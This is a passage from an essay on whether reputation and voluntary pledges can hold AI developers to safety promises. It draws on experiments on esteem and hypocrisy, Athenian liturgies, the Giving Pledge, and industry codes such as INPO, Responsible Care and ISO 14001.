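### Neighbours and donors

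The best field evidence comes from California. Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment*, worked with an electricity company that wanted permission to turn down customers' air conditioning remotely when a blackout was likely. They posted sign-up sheets in shared areas, usually by the mailboxes. Some sheets asked for a name and unit number, while others asked only for a code that neighbours couldn't trace. Among 1,408 residents, 3.0% signed up where the sheets used codes and 8.8% where they used names. The company had previously offered customers $25 to join, which raised participation by about 0.9 percentage points. Yoeli and colleagues estimated that the company would have had to offer $174 to match the effect of using names.

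Names increased sign-ups more among owners than among renters. Sign-ups rose from 2.4% to 9.9% among owners but only from 4.5% to 5.9% among renters, and the renters' increase could be due to chance. This fits the idea of a reputational bond, because owners usually expect to stay longer and so have more use for their neighbours' good opinion. Owners and renters also differ in other ways, but the result held after controlling for several of these differences, including past electricity use and missed payments.

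A further check is less convincing than it first appears. The researchers sent another 1,005 people a mailing that didn't mention the public benefit, expecting names to matter less if residents no longer saw signing up as public-spirited. The gap did shrink, to 6.1% with codes and 8.6% with names. But the rate with names was almost the same as before, while the anonymous rate had about doubled. There is no obvious theoretical reason why leaving out the public good should make people more willing to sign up in private. The main result doesn't depend on this check. Its more obvious limit is that more than nine in ten residents still didn't sign up when their neighbours could see.

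Raihani and Smith (2015) found that donors compete on online fundraising pages, where each can see what earlier donors gave. Men responded most strongly to another man's large gift when the fundraiser was an attractive woman. *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers* distinguishes between matching others' gifts to avoid looking immoral and exceeding them to look morally or economically superior. Matching corresponds to ordinary decency in Bénabou and Tirole's model, and exceeding corresponds to heroism. Anthropic's delay to a training run looks more like an attempt to exceed what other developers do, though it may also have had other motives.

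Not every donor wants public credit. In *Examining charitable giving in real-world online donations*, a 2019 study of the fundraising site GoFundMe, 21% of donations were anonymous. People who give anonymously must have reasons other than public credit, and some of the people who run AI companies might too.

### When competition makes behaviour worse

Competition for rank improves behaviour only if the ranking measures something good. In *Does Competition Affect Giving?*, Duffy and Kornienko (2005) had players divide money between themselves and others, and ranked them publicly by how much they gave, by how much they kept, or on a spurious basis. The wish to compete could encourage or discourage giving, much as competing on caution and competing on capability push AI developers in opposite directions.

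Even a sensible ranking can tempt people to cheat. In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) paid participants a flat wage, so a higher rank brought no extra money. People worked harder on average when they learned how they compared with others. But some paid to sabotage other people's work or inflate their own output, and average performance fell sharply once sabotage was possible. Giving participants a shared group identity reduced sabotage among peers but increased rivalry within the group.

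An AI company could inflate its rank by publishing only the safety tests its models pass, or lower a rival's by leaking stories about the rival's failures. Both are cheaper than making a model safer. The temptation is probably stronger for companies than for these participants, since a company's rank can bring it money and recruits.

In Kellogg Insight's *Nice Guys Finish Last*, the researcher Livingston explains that giving to the group makes people look admirable but less dominant, so they often lose out in competitive contexts. Hardy and Van Vugt's students chose the most generous person to lead a cooperative task, but a government that believes it is in an arms race may choose differently.

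Material rewards can weaken the effect of esteem on giving by putting the giver's motives in doubt, as Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts. Researchers tested this prediction on 161 Princeton undergraduates, who raised money for a charity by repeatedly pressing two keys for up to five minutes. When they thought other students approved of the charity, those who earned nothing for themselves completed an average of 548 pairs of key presses in private and 822 in public. Those who also earned money for themselves averaged 740 in private and 702 in public, where they had to tell the room they were being paid.

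Fatigue doesn't explain the result, since students with a strong financial incentive managed 1,290 pairs. Students had worked hard for the esteem of others, and being paid themselves seems to have removed much of that motivation. In a similar trial on exercise bikes at a university gym, payment increased the distance people cycled only when they rode in a private room, although that trial did not assign payment at random. Outsiders may likewise give a company less credit for signing a safety pledge if they know the pledge will help it win government contracts. The company would then have less reputation to gain by doing more than the contract requires.

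### How people judge hypocrites

A company that makes a promise and breaks it may look worse than one that never promised anything. Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and Rand studied this reaction in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017). They argue that people dislike hypocrites because condemning a wrong falsely signals that the hypocrite doesn't commit it.

The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes five online studies behind the claim in its title. In one, 619 people read about characters discussing somebody else's misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. Readers thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only if they had no information about how that character behaved. In another, condemning a wrong improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that." A chief executive who condemns recklessness in the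 industry might therefore gain more credit than one who describes the company's own precautions, at least while outsiders can't see how either company behaves.

In the third study, pretending to be good lowered people's opinion of a character once the truth was known. The characters had privately done something mildly wrong, such as downloading music illegally. Those who had said nothing about it beforehand scored 45 on average, those who had denied doing it scored 36, and those who had condemned it scored 32. A replication with 338 people produced scores of 47, 36 and 35, which strongly supports the penalty for pretending to be good. It is less certain that people dislike hypocrites more than plain liars, because the replication found no clear difference but was too small to rule one out.

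Admitting the fault removed the penalty. People judged "honest hypocrites", who condemned a wrong but admitted that they sometimes committed it, no more harshly than people who committed it and kept quiet. Admitting an unrelated fault did not help. A developer that admits it has fallen short of a particular promise might therefore escape the extra blame for hypocrisy, but general remarks that everyone is imperfect would not help it.

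Being candid in advance may be harder. An account on the website of SPSP, a society of social psychologists, reports that work by Huppert and colleagues (2023) found that people who admit to moral nuance face a greater social penalty than hypocrites do. The research compared people who took an absolute stance against lying with people who allowed for exceptions. If companies face the same reaction, a company will earn more esteem by saying "we will never release a dangerous model" than by saying "we will hold back a dangerous model unless a rival is about to release one", even if the second statement is the true one.

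The penalty for hypocrisy also varies by country. In three experiments, having preached against a misdeed added less to the blame a wrongdoer received from participants in Indonesia, India and Japan than from Americans. A company that seeks approval mainly outside the United States may therefore suffer less damage to its reputation when it breaks a promise.

### From students to companies

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. A student who gave all 100 pence to the group lost 33 of them, and the Californian residents risked a few warm afternoons. Delaying the main training run of a frontier model by six weeks is a far larger sacrifice. But a company's good name is also worth far more than a student's, so the experiments don't show whether an AI developer's reputation is worth more to it than such a delay.

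Visibility is a more serious difference. Hardy and Van Vugt reported the exact amount of every gift, and nobody could dispute the figures. An AI developer mostly reports on itself, and outsiders hear its promises long before they can observe its conduct. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review from 2021, lists reliable information among the conditions that determine whether building a good reputation is worthwhile. Without reliable information, people tend to judge others by what they say, as readers in Jordan and colleagues' study did when they knew nothing about a character's behaviour.

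The observers in these games also had good reason to look closely, because they could expect to get more money back from a generous partner. An investor in an AI company, by contrast, profits if the company skips a costly delay and nothing goes wrong, and a customer may care more about a capable model than about how carefully the developer tested it. Such investors and customers may prefer not to know how careful the developer was. Batistoni and colleagues' choosers picked the more generous helper almost every time, but they had no financial incentive to pick the less generous one.

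Generous players also had little to lose to rivals. Of these experiments, Hardy and Van Vugt's came closest to a race, because it paid only the ten highest earners. A student who gave freely was therefore less likely to receive any money, but the most anyone could win was about £3. The race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* came much closer to the position of AI developers, and the experiments on generosity lacked the pressure its title describes.

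Finally, the participants were individuals who made their own decisions and bore the consequences. A company's promise depends on executives, directors and investors, and the executive who announced it may have left by the time it becomes expensive to keep. But the leaders of the largest AI companies often make these promises under their own names, in front of a small group of rivals whom they expect to keep meeting. Their situation somewhat resembles that of the Californian apartment owners, who signed up in much greater numbers once their neighbours could read the list.

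## The record of elite pledges, from Athens to the Giving Pledge

The sums in those experiments were small, but rich people have also competed for honour by spending large parts of their fortunes. Classical Athens required them to pay for warships and festivals, and they competed to do it well. Modern elites have mostly made voluntary promises. Billionaires have pledged to give away half their wealth, chief executives to look after others besides their shareholders, and AI founders to donate most of their stock.

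### Warships, festivals and honour in Athens

Athens paid for much of its navy and many of its festivals through liturgies, public duties that rich men performed at their own expense. The Foundation of the Hellenic World, a Greek cultural institution, lists the trierarchy as the most expensive, since it meant maintaining and manning a warship for a year. Another important liturgy, the choregia, required paying to prepare a chorus for a dramatic or musical performance. Together, rich Athenians performed about a hundred liturgies a year.

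Wealthy Athenians could win honour by paying for festivals and warships. Festival sponsors competed for prizes, and some winners put up monuments to their victories. Athens sometimes gave a crown to the trierarch (the sponsor of a warship) who had his ship ready first. One defendant, in a speech written by the orator Lysias, told the jury that he had spent more than four times what the law required. He evidently expected the jurors, who were ordinary citizens, to think better of him for it.

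The duty itself was compulsory. A rich man could volunteer, but officials could also nominate him, and he then had a way out that Todd (2003) describes in a guide to Athenian legal terms. It worked as follows:

1. The nominated man named another citizen who he said was richer and better qualified to perform the duty.
2. If the second man agreed that he was richer, he had to take the duty over.
3. If the second man claimed to be poorer, the challenger could insist that they exchange all their property. The challenger would then perform the duty himself, as the new owner of what he had said was the larger estate.

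Athenians called this antidosis, "a giving in exchange". Many disputes ended with a jury deciding which man should pay.

The threat of an exchange gave both men a reason to be truthful. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's trierarchy costs 1 talent, and a nominated man with an estate of 10 talents challenges a neighbour with 15. The neighbour will have 14 left if he pays for the ship and only 10 if he exchanges estates, so he pays for the ship. If the neighbour has only 8 talents, he will gladly exchange, and the challenger will have 7 left after paying for the ship. He would have had 9 if he had paid without making a challenge. A challenger therefore gains only if the other man is richer. Officials didn't need to know how rich everyone was, because they could rely on nominated men, who had a strong reason to find out.

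Antidosis didn't make everyone willing to serve. Kaiser (2007), in *The Athenian Trierarchy*, analyses the system as a game in which citizens lack full information about one another. The game has several equilibria, or stable patterns of behaviour, in which citizens may or may not volunteer. The same rules could therefore coexist with eager service at one time and widespread avoidance at another.

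Matthew Christ studied Athenians who avoided liturgies in *Liturgy Avoidance and Antidosis in Classical Athens* (1990). In a later book, *The Bad Citizen in Classical Athens*, he argues that Athenians shrewdly balanced the ideal of self-sacrifice against self-interest. Some trierarchs spent as little as they could. One, Polycles, failed to take charge of his ship on time, so his predecessor, Apollodorus, had to serve several more months. The most drastic way to avoid a liturgy was to hide one's wealth, which also defeated antidosis. If the neighbour in the example had concealed 7 of his 15 talents, the challenger would have seen only 8 and left him alone.

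It is hard to say how common such evasion was. Cecchet points out in *Tax Evaders in Classical Athens?* that many surviving speeches accuse people of evading these duties, but there is little evidence of how the accused saw the matter. Speakers may have exaggerated to win their cases. Still, they clearly thought the accusation would hurt, so evasion put a man's reputation at risk.

By the fourth century BC, Athens was finding it harder to get people to take on liturgies. A law of 358/7 spread the cost of the trierarchy over groups drawn from the 1,200 richest citizens. Foster writes in *The Trierarchy, Financial Syndication, and Impersonal Intermediation* that several contemporaries believed the law devalued *philotimia*, the love of honour that was supposed to motivate rich men to serve. That is plausible, since a man who pays a share of a ship's costs stands out less than one who pays for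 the whole ship.

Compulsion and status probably accounted for different parts of what Athens received. The law could make a man pay for a ship, and his rivals could stop him from passing the duty to somebody poorer. Neither can explain why Lysias's client spent four times the required amount. Competition for honour explains that better, but it added to a minimum that the courts would enforce.

### What signers of the Giving Pledge promise

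Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge in August 2010. Signers promise to give at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or at death, and most publish a letter explaining why. By mid-2025, 256 individuals, couples and families had signed, including about 13% of American billionaires.

Signing the Giving Pledge is voluntary, and the organisers have said they don't track who has given what. The fullest attempt to do so is *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025), published by the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group that wants higher taxes on great wealth and tighter rules for charitable foundations. The report uses foundations' tax returns, press reports and donors' own announcements to estimate what American signers have given. It concentrates on the 57 who signed in 2010, counting each couple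 or family as one.

Of those 57, 32 were still billionaires in 2025. Their combined wealth had grown by 283% since 2010, or 166% after inflation, to $908 billion. Collins and colleagues calculated each signer's total gifts as a share of those gifts plus the signer's current wealth. The average for the 32 was 17.8%. Only Laura and John Arnold exceeded 50%, having given about $4.76 billion and kept $2.93 billion.

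Death is a better test because it is the deadline for keeping the promise. Of the 22 American signers who had died, eight had given away at least half their wealth, either in life or through their estates. The average share given was 43%. Only Chuck Feeney, who made his money in duty-free shops, had given away his whole fortune before he died. Collins and colleagues count 13 others who fell short, which leaves one unaccounted for, and they note that some estates were still unsettled.

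In response to the figures on living signers, defenders of the Pledge can fairly point out that none of them has broken the promise yet, because they have until they die to give half their wealth. Taryn Jensen, the Pledge's interim head, told Angelo that many signers had already met their commitments and others were still working toward them (*Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge*, 2026). She didn't give a number, and the Pledge would find it hard to produce one because it doesn't track gifts.

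The method of counting also makes people who gave early look less generous. Suppose a signer had $1 billion in 2010 and gave away $500 million at once. If the rest then grew by 283%, it would have reached about $1.9 billion by 2025, and the signer would appear to have given only 21%. Collins and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they say that donors would have been richer by "at least" the amount they gave. But the signer would still have $1.9 billion, and somebody who expected half of that to go to charity could reasonably be disappointed. Both the signer and the disappointed observer can claim to be right, because the promise doesn't say when to measure a signer's wealth.

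Critics and defenders also disagree over what counts as giving. Collins and colleagues estimate that the 2010 signers gave $206 billion, 80% of it to private foundations, usually ones that they or their relatives control. A donor gets a tax deduction as soon as the foundation receives the money, but working charities may wait years for it. Defenders can reply that the donor cannot take the money back, and that the foundations of living 2010 signers paid out a median of 9.2% of their assets in 2023, above the legal minimum of 5%. The estimates may also miss a good deal of giving, because some signers prefer to give privately. Donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose holders recommend grants later, also don't have to name their donors.

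Even a signer who keeps the promise may have intended to give the money anyway. In 2006, four years before the Pledge began, Buffett had already committed to giving away his stock, and Feeney's example helped inspire the Pledge's founders. The investor George Soros never signed, yet Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that he has given away 76% of his fortune. To measure the Pledge's effect, researchers would need to compare signers with similar billionaires who didn't sign, which Collins and colleagues did not attempt.

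Keeping the Pledge does not necessarily require much personal sacrifice either. In *My Philanthropic Pledge*, Buffett (2010) promised more than 99% of his wealth to philanthropy and wrote that his family would "give up nothing we need or want" by fulfilling the promise. He contrasted this with people who put money in a collection plate and go without a dinner out as a result. Signing requires even less sacrifice than giving, since a signer who means to give nothing can publish the same kind of letter and will not be alive to face the consequences if the estate falls short.

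Buffett died on December 1, 2026, leaving about $157.5 billion, so his promise now depends on other people. Hanson (2026), in *What will happen to Warren Buffett's fortune?*, reports that he had already given away at least $66 billion of stock, and that his three children are to transfer the rest to four family foundations by the end of 2034. In 2010 Buffett wanted charities to spend the proceeds within a decade of his estate being settled. The newer deadline applies only to the transfer of shares, so the foundations may spend the money later. In July 2026 he also stopped giving to the Gates Foundation, which had been the main recipient of his gifts for years. These changes don't break his promise to give the money to philanthropy, which shows that a signer can substantially change the schedule and the recipients and still keep the promise.

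### Leaving the Pledge

Competition for esteem seems to have helped the Giving Pledge in its early years, when more than a hundred billionaires joined. Only four signed in 2024 and 14 in 2025. The investor Peter Thiel has been urging signers to leave. *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as 'Billionaire Backlash' Grows* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Thiel has approached about a dozen of them, and that he says most of those he has talked to regret signing.

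One of them was Elon Musk, who signed in 2012. Thiel warned him that his money would go to left-wing organisations chosen by Gates. *Peter Thiel says he warned Elon Musk to ditch donating* (Coacci, 2025) repeats Thiel's account, in which Musk asked whether he was supposed to give the money to his children instead, and Thiel answered that giving it to Gates would be much worse. In fact, signers choose their own causes, and Ron Conway, a venture capitalist close to Gates, rejects the idea that the Pledge favours liberal ones.

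Few signers have openly left. The letter from Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, disappeared from the Pledge's website in 2024 without public explanation. Larry Ellison of Oracle said in 2025 that he was "amending" his commitment so that he could fund his own research institute and for-profit ventures that the Pledge doesn't cover. Neither seems to have suffered much for it. Buffett still called the Pledge "quite a success" in 2026, but the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) thought it good news that billionaires were leaving.

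Thiel and his allies argue that successful businesses do more good than philanthropy. A billionaire who agrees with them, or mixes with people who do, may now gain standing by leaving the Giving Pledge. A developer's reputation for caution could lose its value in the same way if influential people in the industry who once admired caution came to see it as a sign of weakness or of the wrong politics. They would then no longer want the developer to keep its promises.

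### The chief executives' promise of 2019

The Business Roundtable, an association of the chief executives of large American companies, had held since 1997 that companies exist mainly to serve their shareholders. In August 2019, 181 of its members signed a new statement committing to lead their companies for the benefit of all stakeholders: customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. They set no targets or deadlines, and didn't explain what a company should do when these groups' interests conflict.

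The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita contacted the companies to ask who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, only one said its board had approved it. Boards normally vote on major changes in a company's direction, so Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020) that the chief executives hadn't expected to make any.

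A later study, *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, examined the governance documents of more than 100 public companies whose chief executives had signed the statement. At the end of 2020, most of these companies still had guidelines that put shareholders first. When shareholders proposed that companies act on the statement, most of the companies replied that signing it required no changes. The companies in the study also continued to pay directors in ways that rewarded a higher share price and took no account of how other stakeholders fared.

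In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, the accounting researchers Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal compared the signatories' conduct with that of other companies in the same industries. The signatories had broken environmental and labour rules more often and paid more in penalties.

When the Business Roundtable published the statement, it said that its older language no longer described how its members ran their companies. That suggests a reply to Bebchuk and Tallarita, because if the signatories already served all their stakeholders, they had no reason to hold a board vote or rewrite their guidelines. This is a fair defence against the charge that they broke a promise, but it also means that the statement committed them to nothing new, although many people took it for a change of course.

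A company could also treat its workers better without changing its governance documents, so the documents are only indirect evidence of its conduct. The comparison of violations is more direct, but large and prominent companies attract more inspections, and statistical adjustments may not fully remove that difference. Comparing signatories with other companies also can't show whether signing made any of them behave better or worse. It is still strong evidence against treating a signature as a sign of good conduct.

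Bebchuk and Tallarita worried that such promises could do harm even if they changed nothing inside the companies. If the public believes that chief executives will protect workers and communities, it may put less pressure on governments to protect them by law. Voluntary promises about AI safety carry the same risk, particularly when companies make them while legislators are deciding whether to act.

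### What AI founders have pledged

Several leaders of AI companies have signed the Giving Pledge, including Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The pledge's organisers don't check what signatories give. Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, signed in 2010, and their wealth has since grown by more than 4,000%. They give some of their money through a limited liability company, which can keep its grants private.

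Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised a larger share of their wealth, pledging to give away 80% of their personal stakes in the company. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its filing for the sale makes the size of the pledge unusually easy to calculate. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the filing lists about 240 million shares for each founder. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at the last private share price. Less than a month later, the pledge was worth $112 billion at the public sale price, though none of the founders had promised anything more.

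The filing also makes clear that nobody can enforce the pledge. It describes the founders' promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Restrictions on disposing of their shares may last until November 2027, so a lack of large gifts before then would be weak evidence of bad faith.

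American securities rules require directors and senior officers of listed companies to report gifts of shares within two business days, so outsiders will be able to check whether founders in those positions have given away the stock they claim to have given. The reports will show much less about what happens to the money afterwards. A founder could put shares into a donor-advised fund, which has no annual payout requirement, and leave them there for years.

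Anthropic has also set up a Public Benefit Fund. Canelakes reports that the company has contributed 846.8 million shares to it, worth about $74 billion in late November. But Anthropic still controls the shares because it wholly owns the fund, and it has not announced when the fund will start paying money out. Lake (2026), in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*, adds that the commitment is subject to stockholders' approval and that Clark is likely to be one of the fund's first managers.

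A founder who gives away every promised share has still made no commitment to develop AI more carefully. The pledge may weaken the founder's temptation to cut corners, since a founder who honors it will keep only a fifth of any rise in the stock's value. But the other four fifths would go to causes the founder cares about, and those causes also benefit if the company grows quickly. Recruits and officials who admire the founders' generosity should therefore be cautious about treating it as evidence about the company's safety practices.

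### Why some promises were harder to evade

The cases differ in whether the act was specific, whether it had a date, whether others could see it, and whether a rival could challenge somebody who failed to perform it.

| Case | Specific act | Date | What others can see | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athenian trierarchy | Maintain and man a warship | One year of service | The ship, and whatever wealth its trierarch has not hidden | A fellow citizen, by antidosis or in court |
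| Giving Pledge | Give away at least half of one's wealth | By death | Gifts to foundations, but often not gifts through other channels | None |
| Business Roundtable statement | None | None | Governance documents and legal violations | Shareholders can propose changes |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | Give away 80% of personal shares | None | Initial stakes and some transfers of shares | None |

The Giving Pledge comes fairly close to the trierarchy in how clearly it defines what is owed, since signers promise half of their fortune. Its main weakness is that it falls due when the signer dies, and reputation can hold people to a promise only while they still have a use for their good name. Signers could address this by putting the gift into a binding trust while they are alive, or by promising a fixed sum each year.

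An Athenian who wanted to avoid paying for a ship gained directly by finding someone richer. None of the modern promises offers a similar incentive, and a generous signer of the Giving Pledge, for example, gains nothing by exposing a stingy one. Athenian courts could also compel people to pay, so we can't tell from Athens how well challenges between rivals would work without legal enforcement.

AI developers resemble the trierarchs more than the billionaires in this respect. A company that delays a model to keep a promise loses ground to any rival that made the same promise and ignored it, so it has a strong reason to check whether the rival kept its word. But a developer can't inspect a rival's unreleased models the way an Athenian could look at his neighbour's fields and get some idea of his wealth. It also has no procedure like antidosis for forcing the rival to prove what it says about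 those models.

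## Industry codes: nuclear power, chemicals and banking

Since the early 1980s, American electricity companies have sent engineers to check each other's nuclear plants, because an accident at one plant had damaged the reputation of them all. Chemical makers and banks also drew up codes to protect a shared reputation, but the results were much weaker.

### One reputation for a whole industry

When outsiders can't tell careful companies from careless ones, they may blame the whole industry for one company's disaster. In the model in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996), people see only part of each group member's record, so they judge the member partly by the group. If the group has a bad name, they place little trust even in honest members, who then gain little from being honest. Members then behave worse, which confirms the bad name, and newcomers can inherit it long after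 the original wrongdoers have left. A disaster at one AI developer might similarly reduce what the others can gain by being careful.

King, Lenox and Barnett (2002), in *Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem*, treat a shared reputation as a commons, like a pasture that every farmer uses and nobody has enough reason to protect. The companies that share it are tempted to free-ride, as in a public goods game. Suppose five companies share a reputation, and a precaution costs the company that takes it 8 but saves each of the five an expected loss of 4. No company will take it alone, though all would gain if everyone did.

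Each company also gains 4 whenever a rival takes the precaution, so it has a reason to police the rival. But if inspecting the rival and making it comply costs 5, no company will do that alone either. A jointly funded inspectorate can work because four companies that split the cost pay only 1.25 each and all come out ahead.

A company can also try to distinguish itself from its rivals, so that their accidents hurt it less. AI developers do this when they advertise their safety research, and they may profit from a competitor's accident, since a customer who loses faith in ChatGPT can switch to Claude. Officials are more likely than customers to treat the companies alike. In June 2026 the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. OpenAI, hoping to avoid a similar freeze, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, according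 to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a relief valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania. That December the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards, inspect plants and circulate warnings about incidents like the one at Davis-Besse. Every company that operates a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to it.

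*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, is the fullest study of INPO's first years. Its title refers to the executives' belief that another serious accident anywhere could destroy the industry, however well the other companies ran their plants.

INPO inspects each plant roughly every two years. A team that includes engineers from other electricity companies spends about two weeks there, watching operators and maintenance crews work and reading the paperwork. The team discusses its findings with the plant's managers and then with the company's chief executive. The company must say how it will fix each problem, and the next team checks whether it did.

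INPO also grades the plants, and the chief executives see how they all compare at an annual meeting. The head of a company with a badly run plant has to face peers whose businesses it endangers. These executives understand the grades and have a strong reason to care about them, so they are a far better audience for a safety record than the general public.

The public does not see the grades. A campaign group tried to obtain INPO's reports from the federal regulator under freedom of information law, but an appeals court ruled against it in 1992. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it also means outsiders must take the quality of the inspections largely on trust.

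Poor grades also cost companies money. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers their grades when setting premiums. Federal law ties the companies' finances together more directly. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the responsible company's insurance, every other reactor operator must help pay. Congress raised the maximum contribution to $63 million per reactor in 1988.

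The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs this system with its power to close plants. Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much that power matters. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, to change much. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

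Defenders and critics of self-regulation can both cite this case. INPO went further than the NRC had by criticizing how the company's leaders managed it. But years of bad reports and disapproval from peers had not persuaded those leaders to change until a government agency stopped them from selling the plant's electricity.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors have run much more reliably since INPO was founded. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. By the early 1990s it had one or two. Reactors produced 56% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

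Researchers can't easily tell how much of this INPO caused, because every operator joined and there are no non-members to compare. The NRC also tightened its rules on training, equipment and emergency planning after 1979, and operators gained experience with reactors that had often been new and troublesome in the 1970s. Companies also had a commercial motive to prevent unexpected shutdowns, since a reactor earns nothing until it restarts.

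Changes in ownership explain some of the later gains. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, Davis and Wolfram (2012) found that restructuring the electricity industry raised the operating performance of the affected reactors by about 10%. But most of that restructuring came in the late 1990s and after, so it can't explain the sharp fall in unplanned shutdowns in the 1980s. INPO and the NRC are more plausible causes of that fall, and they worked on the same plants at the same time.

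INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had developed over several years, and both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant during that time.

INPO is still the best example of an industry policing itself, but the electricity companies had advantages that AI developers lack. Most of them had a local monopoly, so a company could close a reactor for repairs without losing customers to a neighbour. They could share what they learned without helping a competitor. They also expected to need their reputations for a long time, since the NRC licenses reactors for 40 years. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by contrast, Hassabis expects AI with all the brain's cognitive capabilities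 in "only a few short years".

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's equivalent of Three Mile Island came in December 1984, when a leak of poisonous gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Canadian chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members had to accept principles and codes on matters such as pollution, transport and worker safety. For more than a decade, they did not need independent certification that they followed the codes, and companies that ignored them faced no real penalty.

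King and Lenox (2000) tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using toxic emissions reported between 1987 and 1996 for about 3,600 facilities owned by some 1,500 firms. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. Once the programme was running, its members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

Joining might not have caused that difference, because pollution at the companies that joined may already have been following a different trend. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data from 1988 to 2001 on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling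 by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase offset roughly four years of decline. Their correction depends on assumptions about why companies joined, but it is hard to read either study as evidence that the code made plants cleaner.

Responsible Care may have prevented accidents, though. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that the program reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or 69%. An explosion can kill workers, wreck equipment and make the news, so a company has strong reasons of its own to prevent one, but few people trace a slow release of chemicals to a particular plant. If the same contrast holds for AI, an industry code would do more to prevent failures that immediately embarrass a company than to reduce risks that build up unnoticed.

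Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company hurt the share prices of others, and that this effect shrank after the industry adopted its Responsible Care code. The programme seems to have protected members' reputations even though it did not reduce their pollution. That would be an excellent result for Bénabou and Tirole's esteem-seekers but was a poor one for the public, especially if the programme made stricter laws seem less urgent.

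### Audits, and who pays the auditor

ISO 14001, a different kind of code, has a better record. This international standard, first published in 1996, requires an organisation to set environmental goals, assign responsibility for them and correct its mistakes. It sets no limits on pollution, but a facility must pass an audit by an outside firm to get a certificate, and further audits to keep it.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied more than 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with air pollution law. They suggest that the certificate is worth earning because customers, regulators and neighbours recognise it. The study tested compliance with existing law at facilities that the government also inspected, so the standard may work best as an addition to regulation.

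The United Nations Global Compact has almost none of these mechanisms. Since 2000, companies have joined by endorsing broad principles on human rights, labour and the environment (and later corruption). They must report on their progress and can be expelled if they don't, but nobody checks whether the reports are true, so members can benefit from the UN's reputation without making expensive changes. Berliner and Prakash (2015), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, compared members with non-members among almost 3,000 American firms from 2000 to 2010. Members did worse on the costly and fundamental measures of human rights and environmental performance, and better only on more superficial ones.

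Outside audits do not solve the problem if the auditor depends on the company for work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required plants to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was often well above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed rate from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

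AI developers mostly still use the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observes that claims about AI systems' safety rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. The Gujarat experiment suggests that an industry body could do considerable good just by choosing the assessors and paying them from a common fund.

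### The banks that changed their minds

Chemical companies mostly stayed in Responsible Care because membership required little of them. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance shows that members may leave when membership itself becomes unpopular.

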